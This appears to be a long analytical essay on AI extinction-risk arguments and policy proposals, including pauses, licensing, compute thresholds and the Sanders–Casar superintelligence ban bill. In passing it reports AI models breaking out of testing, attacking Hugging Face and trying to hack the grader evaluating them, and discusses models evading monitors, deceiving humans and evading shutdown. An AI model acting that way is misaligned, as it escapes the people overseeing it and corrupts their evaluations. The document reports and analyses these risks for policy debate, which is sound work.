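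The best reply to the objection that access is enough is that lessons from present models may not apply to future ones. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later systems. This is plausible, but it also weakens the developers' own argument. If lessons from today's model don't apply to the next one, lessons from that one may not apply to its successor, and researchers could reach superintelligence little better prepared than they are now. Building step by step is justified only if researchers can learn enough from each model to make the next one safe, but not enough from the present model to make all later ones safe.

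Developers could test this by recording which failures they expect from each new model before training it. A series of accurate forecasts would be good evidence that they can train the next model safely, and a series of bad ones would be a reason to stop.

Pachocki also hopes that AI will do alignment research. This is a reason to build stronger models even if researchers can still learn much from existing ones, which may not do alignment research well enough. But a system that can do alignment research can probably do other AI research too. Mowshowitz points out that an automated alignment researcher and recursive self-improvement look like very similar stages of the technology. So this reason fails once the AI doing the research is as dangerous as the system it is supposed to make safe.

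In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, treats the ability to hold back as a requirement separate from better safety methods and better risk evaluation. In his view, a company could make rapid progress on the other two and still be unable to stop when its own evaluations showed that it should. Coxon objects to the speed, writing in the resignation thread quoted in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* that anyone trying to "speedrun alignment" should have extraordinary confidence that no better path exists.

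### Gradual release

OpenAI's main argument is for releasing models as well as building them. The company writes that it used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap from toy problems to world-changing ability. If that were right, the only way to prepare would be to practise by treating weak systems with great caution, as OpenAI did when it initially held back its GPT-2 model in 2019. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

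OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition also benefits everyone else, by giving people time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and pass laws while the stakes are relatively low. Some defenders of gradual release also worry that if developers stopped training while factories kept making chips, developers might later train a far stronger model all at once. This is a fair objection to halting only training, but it doesn't apply to a halt that also covers chips, such as the one Fithian and Holliday described.

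Gradual release works if AI improves in small steps and people can recover from the failures at each step, as they have so far. But an AI's abilities can improve smoothly while the consequences change suddenly. If an AI is slightly too weak to evade its monitors, its developers catch it and learn something, but if the next one is slightly stronger, they may learn nothing until it is too late. Down To Earth compares OpenAI's approach to getting as close as possible to a cliff edge to see what the jump looks like. The comparison would be unfair if OpenAI could tell how close it was to building a dangerous system, but it has not shown that it can.

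The steps may also be getting larger. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. Models can also be dangerous before release, and releasing them in stages does not address what they do in earlier tests. By his account, the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hack the "grader" that was evaluating their performance.

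Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disputes the company's account of its own past. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports his view that OpenAI was already learning step by step when it released GPT-2 in stages. If so, caution and gradual release were compatible even then. His larger complaint, in Fortune (2025), is that OpenAI's account makes it favour releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That standard seems backwards for an extinction risk, since such evidence might not appear until the disaster itself.

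OpenAI's document acknowledges that some models may pose unacceptable risks even relative to their benefits. It says the company would work hard to reduce those risks, and might restrict such a model to trusted users or release only the tools the model had developed. These limits apply to who may use a model, and the document doesn't describe a model that OpenAI would decline to build. In any case, a company could release its existing models in stages for years without training another. Gradual release no longer justifies building more models when a single failure might be impossible to recover from.

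### A careful company at the frontier

Amodei also wants Anthropic to influence other developers through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits choose the company because of it. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks Anthropic can make AI less risky overall this way than if the company did not exist.

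The best public evidence is OpenAI's decision to match Anthropic's promise on independent evaluators. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also said they supported Amodei's September plan, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown. Amodei's account of recruiting is harder to assess because he names no practices or companies. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

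Competitors can also influence a company that builds AI to make it safer. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists did much to keep DNA research from outrunning safety, with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. A closer example is Anthropic, which retreated in February from its promise to pause. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends such promises as first versions that companies should try out and improve. He suggests that critics focus less on the promises' lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise them and whether companies resolve the open questions. But a company can also revise a promise by deleting the hardest part, so critics should check whether each revision made it stronger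 or weaker.

The more serious drawback is that leading the field accelerates it. Amodei admits this, and also that Anthropic has more influence when it leads. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to "race to the top", which pushes other companies to join both races, and that its idea of "the top" is far too low. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, the method still works for a company that isn't in the lead, though less powerfully.

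A careful company can lower the risk of extinction by setting an example, but raise it by bringing superintelligence sooner, and these effects can cancel out. Suppose, hypothetically, that its example lowers the risk from 20% to 15%, but its presence brings superintelligence two years sooner. If each of those years would have cut the risk by a tenth, the risk without the company would have fallen from 20% to 16.2%, so the company's benefit is about one percentage point instead of five. If it brings superintelligence three years sooner, the world would be slightly safer without it.

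The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* quotes Ian Prasad Philbrick of Slate, who calls this reasoning a "one-way ratchet toward greater AI risk". Some developers, he writes, have talked themselves into continuing because they believe that otherwise only less conscientious people would be building AI. Anthropic's history fits the description fairly well, since former OpenAI employees founded it and it became OpenAI's main rival.

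Coxon, who has worked at both, is less critical of Anthropic's conduct than his thread suggests. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried about what the pressure to race would make it do later. The argument from influence would fail if that pressure led the company to compromise safety, or if the company sped up its rivals more than it made them safer.

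### Proceeding at a 10% risk

*On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people who accept a risk of extinction once will find reasons to accept it again until it happens, so they must refuse it now. Someone who takes a 10% risk ten times has a 35% chance of surviving. The post allows two exceptions. AI might reduce other extinction risks by at least as much as it adds, or it might prevent a fate worse than extinction, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny.

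A commenter replied that for a laboratory that believes the risk is at least 10%, the decision depends on what would happen if it did not build AI. The laboratory may hope that, if it succeeds, safe AI will protect humanity from then on, which would make 10% the total risk rather than the first of many.

This assumes that one success ends the danger. If it doesn't, and four more developers each take the same risk, the total risk is 41%. OpenAI's leaders have written that they want many companies to succeed rather than one, according to the news site People Matters. Under their plan, every developer would have to build safely to avoid the danger.

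The laboratory must also compare its 10% with the alternatives. One is that a rival builds the same thing. The commenter notes that many people consider only this alternative because they treat a global pause as infeasible. The commenter does not, and argues that literal extinction from causes other than AI seems very unlikely for many decades, so the world could pause for that long at little extra risk and use the time to work out how to align AI.

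With some assumed figures, one can calculate how likely a pause must be before the laboratory should hold back. Suppose that a pause followed by careful development carries a total risk of 3%, and that proceeding eliminates any chance of a pause.

| Risk if a rival builds it | The laboratory should hold back if this gives a pause at least this chance |
|---|---|
| 15% | 42% |
| 12% | 22% |
| 10% | Any chance at all |

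On these assumptions, a laboratory that is much safer than its rivals can therefore justify proceeding if a pause is unlikely, but a laboratory that is no safer cannot if holding back would create even a small chance of one. The decision depends heavily on how safe the laboratory thinks its rivals are, and it has an obvious motive to underestimate their safety.

### What would make a developer stop

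The argument for building AI to make it safer can easily become an argument for never stopping. Developers can say that their methods work if a new model behaves well, and that they need to study it and build a better one if it behaves badly. Because the argument supports building after either result, no one can use it to decide when to stop.

The companies have given some indication of when they would hold back. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses capability thresholds, measured levels of ability beyond which a company requires stated safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* describes Pachocki's November 2026 proposal for limits shared by all developers. He would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

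| Statement | When the company would hold back | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risks: before deployment at the High level, and also during development at the Critical level | How much risk may remain |
| Pachocki, September 2026, quoted by Mowshowitz | OpenAI will withhold further scaling "as needed" | When it is needed |
| Pachocki, November 2026, in The Straits Times | At common limits, until monitoring reaches a concrete milestone | The first limit and its date |
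| Altman and Brockman, November 2026, in Anews | If building superintelligence would surrender human control | How anyone would know beforehand |
| Amodei, November 2026 | If Anthropic came to believe that it could not build AI safely | What evidence would change its mind |

Defenders of the companies can fairly point out that evidence has changed the companies' behaviour. Amodei says he became convinced that the industry must slow down because of two developments in 2026: the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing part in building its successors. Pachocki went further in September, when he said that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. Both statements support building AI more slowly, but neither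 gives a point at which building would end.

Amodei's claim that a halt is "both infeasible and undesirable" makes it even harder to tell when he would stop. Diplomacy might make a halt feasible, but it would not change his belief that developers can build AI safely. His promise to stop depends on that belief, and the people who would have to give up the belief have the most to lose by doing so. The promise would be more credible if Anthropic named in advance the test results that would lead it to stop, and let outsiders judge whether those results had occurred.

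Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China. Development would resume, as slowly as possible, only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. This would shift the burden of proof from critics who want development to stop to developers who want it to resume. But a government that wanted to resume could decide too early that the talks had failed, just as a company that wants to continue can conclude too easily that its models are safe.

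## The policies that people worried about extinction support

Lifland's plan to halt AI research while the United States negotiates with China is stricter than most proposals from people who believe in the risk. Many want little more than better testing, while others want a worldwide ban that governments would enforce by treaty.

A policy can be strict in how much it stops or in how long it lasts, so ranking these policies from mild to strict is a little misleading. A six-month pause stops the next model immediately but ends soon. A permanent ban on superintelligence might stop nothing for years, if developers can keep training stronger models until they get close to superintelligence.

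### Research and outside testing

Funding safety research doesn't restrict AI development, and hardly anyone in this debate opposes it. People who worry about extinction but support only this policy have to assume that researchers will find good enough methods before someone builds a system that needs them. Yudkowsky, who thinks the work could easily take 30 years, can support the funding without expecting it to be enough.

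Testing and disclosure rules place slightly greater demands on developers. A 2025 California law requires them to publish assessments of catastrophic risk and protects whistleblowers, and New York's governor signed a similar law that December. In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. The first three are risk assessments, testing with audits, and independent evaluators embedded in the companies.

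The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would make federal testing compulsory. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill covers any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The developer would have to submit the model to a Department of Energy programme before release, and hand over code, training data and weights on request. The testers would look for loss of control and "scheming behavior", among other things. Developers who refused to take part would pay steep daily fines.

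Under this bill, a developer must take part in the tests but doesn't have to reach a particular score. So the bill lowers the risk of extinction only if the developer or a later Congress acts on bad results. That may not happen, but there is some precedent, since OpenAI restricted a model in 2026 after seeing how it behaved.

Digital Policy Alert's *AI Kill Switch Act including Artificial Intelligence authority governance* (2026) records another bill, a House bill of 23 July that would require certain companies to maintain the technical means to shut down their systems. The companies could keep running those systems in the meantime. A supporter of the bill has to believe that people would notice the danger while the systems could still be shut down. Korman expects this, but Yudkowsky doesn't.

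### Licences and shared limits

Licensing is much stronger than compulsory testing because it lets a regulator refuse permission to release a model. The Trump administration has rejected licensing. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* says that Trump instead signed an order in June creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release.

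Licensing also assumes that officials can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, but the tests they would use have already missed failures in OpenAI's models. A licence for public release would have come too late to stop the OpenAI models that broke out and attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them. Someone who mainly fears loss of control should therefore want a licence for training and internal use as well.

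Capability thresholds are meant to replace the regulator's judgement with a measurement. The common limits that Pachocki proposed on 22 November 2026 rest partly on perplexity, which is 1 divided by the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If the model gave every correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for models.

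Unlike the usual limit on computing power, a perplexity limit still works when training becomes more efficient. If someone discovers a method that needs a tenth of the computing power, a limit of 10²⁵ operations lets through a much stronger model. But perplexity mostly measures the first stage of training. Developers then train models further to complete long tasks, which can make them far more capable without improving their predictions of text. A limit based on perplexity alone would miss those gains, which may be why Pachocki makes it only part of the measure.

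OpenAI's post of 30 November also asked for common standards. People who support thresholds have to assume that a measurable sign of danger exists, that it appears before the danger does, and that all the leading developers will respect it. They can consistently reject a halt today if they would accept one when a model reaches the threshold. Neither Pachocki nor OpenAI has given a number for that threshold.

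### A waiting period before a model builds its successor

Amodei's fourth principle is a set of "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". The most concrete version is his proposal for a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, during which the public could use the model and its developer could train others.

If AI research stays at roughly its present pace, making a company wait 90 days before using a new model in its research would have a modest effect. A company that finishes a new model every three months would always do its research with the previous one. The effect would be much larger if automation cut the time between generations to a few weeks. However fast the research became, a chain of models in which each helps to build the next could complete at most four steps a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait.

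The policy makes sense to someone who thinks that recursive self-improvement is the main route to disaster and that researchers can spot a serious problem in two or three months, but anyone who thinks one more large training run might be fatal would find it inadequate.

Employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July, before Amodei used the slogan in September. His fifth principle is pacing in general, which he distinguishes from stopping or pausing. The difference is partly one of degree, since long enough waits between models would amount to a series of pauses.

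### Pauses with a date or a condition

The six-month pause letter of March 2023 is now mostly of historical interest, but its terms were stricter than people tend to remember. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes the signatories as wanting a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The signatories never asked one company to stop alone, so critics who fault a signatory for not pausing unilaterally have misread the letter.

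One argument in the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" doesn't depend on any particular probability of extinction: "unelected tech leaders" should not decide whether to build minds that might replace us. Someone with a P(doom) of 1% could accept that. But the letter also needed a reason to expect a six-month pause to help. Six months might be enough to write rules for testing, but it was never likely to be enough to solve alignment.

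PauseAI, an activist group founded in 2023, wants an international treaty under which nobody trains more powerful general-purpose models until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Existing models could stay in use. This condition fits the belief that AI could cause extinction better than a fixed date does, because the danger won't end by a set date. But the pause could then last for decades, and PauseAI's supporters have to accept that. They also have to say who decides whether the condition has been met, because developers will probably think it has long before their critics do.

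Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill in March 2026 to stop the construction of new AI data centres. The bill's text, published by his office in *AI Data Center Moratorium*, cites both the pause letter and the Superintelligence Statement of 2025 in support. Existing data centres would keep running, and companies could still use them to train stronger models. The bill would therefore reduce the risk of extinction only if a shortage of computing power held developers back and they could not simply build in other countries. It also appeals to many people for reasons unrelated to extinction. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders has allied with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, against data centres.

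### Bans on superintelligence

The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, whose signatories include Hinton and Bengio, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until there is broad scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in".

The Statement would stop less in the near future than PauseAI's proposal, although it sounds more drastic. PauseAI would halt the next frontier model, while the Statement would let a company train that model and several more, as long as none of them was superintelligent. Someone who likes present AI and expects ordinary progress to stay safe for a while can comfortably sign it.

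The Statement's two conditions for lifting the prohibition rest on different premises. The safety condition follows from believing in the risk, provided that a prohibition would lower that risk without unacceptable downsides. The consent condition would keep the prohibition in place until the public wanted superintelligence, even if scientists agreed that it was safe. A signatory must therefore think that people have a right to refuse even a safe superintelligence, or at least that their refusal should count for a lot.

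A bare prohibition also doesn't specify how anyone would know what it covers. MIRI's draft treaty handles this with its low limit on training runs and its controls on research. MIRI published a longer case for such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes postponing superintelligence until proper safeguards exist, potentially for decades.

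The paper starts from Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, then considers how governments should respond if the chance of extinction were only 10%. This is useful because most people who believe in the risk give estimates much closer to 10% than to Yudkowsky's. In the example of Ruth and Omar, where the treaty cut the risk to 4%, it is still the better choice at 10%. It would not be if enforcement added a large risk of war, or if inspectors missed so much that the risk fell only to 9%. So a supporter who puts the risk at 10% needs a much better argument about verification than one who thinks everyone will die without a treaty.

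### Public ownership

Lazar and colleagues' hypothetical demand also included handing everything over to national governments. A few politicians have since moved slightly towards public ownership, though extinction risk was not their main reason.

In June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to create a sovereign wealth fund (a public investment fund), financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) mentions it as background to his later bill. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill goes further in one respect. Its testing programme would have to propose options for government oversight "including potential nationalization", according to the summary on the legislative website Congress Docket.

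Public ownership would not by itself stop a training run or shut down a model. It lowers the risk of extinction only if private ownership is the reason AI is being developed hastily, and a public owner would be more careful. A government that answered to voters who feared AI might be more careful. But a government racing China could be just as hasty, and a public fund that paid for pensions or cheques out of AI profits would give voters a reason to want the companies to grow. Someone worried about extinction should probably care more about the rules the owner has to follow than about who the owner is.

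### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it three weeks later as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licensing system, so it is the best example of what a strict national law might look like.

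#### What counts as superintelligence

The definition of superintelligence changed before the sponsors introduced the bill. The first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, included any system that showed, or could easily be modified to show, capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A critic could have argued that the best models of that month already qualified. The press release on the bill's introduction, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets a much higher bar by describing an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains".

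Under both versions, a system also counts if it could disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The later version adds the ability to destroy humanity. This alternative test is sensible, since an AI could be dangerous while still worse than people at many things. But it's very hard to apply, because the only conclusive proof that a system could overthrow the government would be for it to do so.

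The bill deals with this by also banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026), from the Hong Kong news site HK01, adds evading shutdown commands, unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement.

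This may be the most important part of the bill. Superintelligence doesn't exist, but models from several companies carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in 2026, and almost any chatbot can deceive someone. Read literally, the ban could cover models that people use now. The sponsors seem to intend a narrower ban. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, and the press release refers to supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities. Much would depend on how the new department defined each characteristic.

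#### The pause and the computing threshold

The pause covers what the bill calls advanced AI, which The Standard says generally means any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A new secretary of artificial intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules.

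Three of the proposals now use such thresholds. The last column of this table assumes a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Proposal | Threshold | What happens above it | Time to reach it on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ | Nobody may train the model | About 3 days |
| Sanders–Casar | 10²⁵ | Training stops until the rules are ready | About 29 days |
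| Hawley–Blumenthal | 10²⁶ | The government tests the model before release | About 290 days |

Under this provision, models already on the market could stay there during the pause, but their developers could not modify them. As The Standard describes it, this ban would seem to cover retraining a model to fix a dangerous flaw, and a sensible law would make an exception for that.

The pause would end when the government had finished its preparations, whether or not anyone had shown that AI was safe, so it is closer to the 2023 letter than to PauseAI's proposal. Its length would depend little on the state of alignment research. A quick and lenient department could end it in months, while a Senate that refused to confirm a secretary might prolong it for years.

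#### The department and the penalties

The Department of Artificial Intelligence would be a cabinet-level body with a board of scientific advisers. Developers would have to submit their plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that the department could also order potentially dangerous systems to be disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. The government could therefore shut down existing AI systems, but it would decide case by case.

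Company decision-makers, and people unconnected to any company, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke certain provisions of the bill. Other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and give up its charter. The government could also seize assets and intellectual property. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which suggests they see the dangers as similar. People who think AI could kill everyone would consider 20 years fairly lenient for recklessly building it.

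Several people who work on AI endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and spoke for himself, said an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. They support the same policy because of different beliefs. Scholz's belief would justify the ban under almost any values, whereas Cerón Uribe's reason depends on not wanting to gamble, like Ruth's refusal to accept a 10% risk of death for great riches.

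The Alliance for Secure AI, which takes the danger seriously, did not agree. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, credited the sponsors with pushing Congress to act but said that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". He had earlier called on Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable deal.

#### Sanders's speech and the new Congress

On 2 December 2026 Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". Common Dreams (2026) reports him saying that the authorities would step in if a toy injured children or a restaurant made its customers sick, yet Congress lets companies sell a product that experts say could kill everyone. He acknowledged that his critics might be right and AI might go well without new laws, but he would "rather be safe than sorry".

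The comparison with restaurants supports licensing better than it supports a ban, because health inspectors close a restaurant when they find a violation and let it reopen once the owner has fixed the problem. Sanders also said most scientists believe AI could become smarter than humans "in the very near future". That claim is stronger than the AI Impacts survey's date of 2042 supports, although many forecasters have since shortened their timelines.

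The bill had almost no chance in the Republican-controlled Congress that received it and remained in committee. Democrats then won both chambers in the 3 November elections. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the House bill's original sponsors, wrote that a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence should be at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, points out that these are three separate demands. A Democrat could vote for the department and reject the ban.

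Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in the session that starts in January. The new majorities make a hearing or a committee vote much more likely, but they don't make the bill likely to become law, because Trump can veto it and Congress would need two thirds of both chambers to override him. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Other prominent Democrats, such as Governors Wes Moore and Gavin Newsom, have backed milder measures. A testing bill with a Republican sponsor seems more likely to pass in the next two years, and a supporter of the ban might reasonably vote for that first.

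### Accepting the risk and opposing a pause

Many people who take extinction seriously think a pause would make it more likely, or would lead to some other disaster instead. They object to line 4 or line 5 of the argument for a shutdown without playing down the danger. Each objection applies much better to some kinds of pause than to others.

#### Less careful places

If the United States stops, developers in other countries can catch up, and they may be less careful. Casar acknowledged that people inside and outside the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. According to Roll Call, he responded that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address worries about China.

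Whether an American pause would lower the risk of extinction depends partly on how much it would reduce the Americans' chance of building superintelligence first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American developers would run a 10% risk of extinction if they built it now and a 5% risk after a pause, while their less careful rivals would run a 20% risk either way. Without a pause, the Americans have a 90% chance of building it first, so the total risk is 11%. If a pause cuts that chance to 50%, the total rises to 12.5%, and the objectors are right. If it cuts the chance only to 80%, the total falls to 8%. The risk is the same with or without a pause if pausing leaves the Americans a 60% chance of being first.

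So the length of the pause matters. If the American lead is 6 to 12 months at most, as Amodei thinks, a three-month pause would use up only part of it. Setting up a new cabinet department and writing its rules could easily take longer than the whole lead, so the objection is serious for the Sanders–Casar bill.

The sponsors have a partial reply, because their bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop others from building superintelligence. Sanders has also urged Trump to discuss a ban with Xi. If export controls keep rivals short of chips, the American lead lasts longer. Amodei also wants export controls and international coordination, but he draws the opposite conclusion about a halt. Supporters can add that Chinese developers learn from American models, so an American pause might slow them too. The case for a national pause depends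 heavily on the size of that effect, which is uncertain.

This objection is much weaker against a treaty that includes China, where the remaining questions are whether China would sign and whether inspectors would catch cheating.

#### A stockpile of unused computing power

Chips and better training methods could accumulate during a pause, allowing developers to jump to a much stronger model when the pause ends. People in the field call this an overhang.

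If the price of computing falls by about 30% a year, the rough figure given earlier, the same budget would buy 1.4 times as much computing after a one-year pause, 6 times as much after five years and 35 times as much after ten. Better training methods would multiply the effect. The objection is therefore weak against a short pause but strong against a long one that covers only training.

Some versions of the overhang argument against a pause are too strong. A model trained after a ten-year pause would be no stronger than the models that would have existed by then without one. Its capabilities would arrive suddenly rather than gradually, but they would still arrive later, and researchers would have had ten more years to work. The overhang makes a pause harmful overall only if practice with intermediate models would have been worth more than those extra years.

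Supporters can also design a pause to avoid this problem, as Fithian and Holliday do by extending it to chips and MIRI does by extending it to research. Governments could also lift the limit gradually. If they let developers double the computing for their largest training runs every six months, clearing a 35-fold backlog would take about two and a half years, leaving time to study the models along the way. Governments would have to keep control of the restart, because a sudden collapse of the agreement would produce the leap that critics fear.

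#### Concentrated control

Whoever enforces a pause must be able to find large computers and stop people from using them, which gives the enforcer power. A pause may also protect the leading companies, because nobody could train a model to compete with theirs. Armin Ronacher opposes Amodei's essay largely because of this worry. Licensing has the same problem if only a few rich companies can afford the paperwork.

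Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the president would appoint the secretary of artificial intelligence, who would adjust the computing threshold and approve or refuse new models. Trump, the current president, told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Someone could fully agree with Sanders about the risk and still not want Trump's appointee to have those powers.

One reply is that racing also concentrates power, possibly much more than a ban would. The first company or government to build and control a superintelligence, if one is possible, might be able to dictate to everyone else. A ban at least forbids the leading developers from building one. The rules can also exempt small users, as MIRI's draft does for clusters of up to 16 H100s. Congress would write the ban on superintelligence into law, so the secretary could not repeal it.

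I find this reply convincing against the view that a pause is obviously worse for liberty, but it doesn't show that a pause is better.

A government that exempted its military from the pause would end up with the most powerful AI and no competitors, which is close to the outcome both sides want to avoid. So anyone who supports a pause and cares about concentrated power should insist that the pause apply to governments too, as Yudkowsky did in 2023.

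#### Too early

Some people worried about extinction, such as Bostrom, would rather pause AI development later than now, and Christiano also wants the sharpest slowdown to come later. If voters and diplomats will tolerate only one long pause, using it on models that can't yet kill anyone would waste it.

A pause takes time to arrange, so people who want to wait before pausing have good reason to support preparations now, such as chip registration, inspections and talks with China. Those who also oppose the preparations are harder to distinguish from people who oppose a pause altogether.

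### What each policy adds to the belief

The table lists the main proposals in rough order of strictness. The supporters it names are examples, and some back a policy for reasons other than extinction risk.

| Policy | Premise it adds to the belief | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Researchers will find good methods in time | Nearly everyone in the debate |
| Compulsory outside testing | Tests reveal dangers, and someone acts on the results | Hawley, Blumenthal, Amodei |
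| Public ownership | A public owner would be more careful than a private one | Sanders, in part |
| Licensing | Officials can tell safe models from dangerous ones | Sanders, Casar |
| Shared capability thresholds | A measurable sign comes before the danger, and all leading developers respect it | Pachocki, OpenAI |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Self-improvement is the main danger, and a few months are enough to spot problems | Amodei |
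| Six-month pause (2023) | A short, verified halt gives enough time for useful rules | More than 1,000 signatories |
| Pause until AI is safe | The reduction in risk is worth a halt that may last decades | PauseAI |
| Ban on superintelligence | People can identify the line before crossing it, and the public has a right to refuse | Hinton, Bengio |
| Sanders–Casar bill | An American halt lowers the risk even before other countries agree | Sanders, Casar, Ansari, some AI company employees |
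| Treaty limiting training and research | States will sign, and inspectors can catch cheating | MIRI |

Almost none of these policies would switch off existing AI systems. MIRI's treaty would do so where inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, and the Sanders–Casar bill might if the new department interpreted the list of precursor characteristics broadly. Even people who want to stop AI development for decades would mostly let the public keep using the chatbots it already has.

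## What surveys show about belief and policy preference

Some critics claim that anyone who really feared extinction would want AI stopped. Pollsters can test this by asking the same people what they believe and what policies they want, but they usually publish the two sets of answers separately. Only two of the surveys below compare the answers person by person, and neither does so for belief in extinction alone.

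### Perceived risk and support for bans

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), the more useful of the two studies, analyses a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. The sample's makeup closely matched the census. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four of these measured perceived risk: "AI is likely to cause human extinction", and three saying that robots or AIs may harm the respondent, people in the United States, or future generations.

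Three statements measured support for slowing AI down through public campaigns or regulation. Three more measured support for bans on developing artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train such systems, and on sentience in AI.

People who saw more risk tended to want stricter policy. The correlation between perceived risk and support was 0.60 for slowing down and 0.64 for bans, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. These are strong correlations by the standards of opinion research. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.64 means that about 72% of people with above-median perceived risk also have above-median support for bans, while the other 28% have below-median support.

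The relation remained after Bullock and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, income, politics, trust and other differences. Among otherwise similar people, those who scored 1.6 points higher on perceived risk scored about 1 point higher on support for bans and 0.8 points higher on support for slowing down.

Trust in government was also associated with more support for both policies, though the effect was much smaller. The measure of trust included whether respondents thought governments could effectively enforce rules on AI development. That belief is close to line 4 of the argument for a shutdown, since a ban that nobody can enforce won't make extinction less likely. So the public seems to take at least one connecting premise into account.

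Some people agree with almost any survey statement, which could inflate these correlations, because agreeing with any of the statements about risk and bans indicates more perceived risk or more support for a ban. But the slowdown scale, which includes a statement against regulation, correlates with perceived risk nearly as strongly. A more serious problem is that only one of the four risk statements mentions extinction, so someone who fears for their job or privacy could score highly on the other three.

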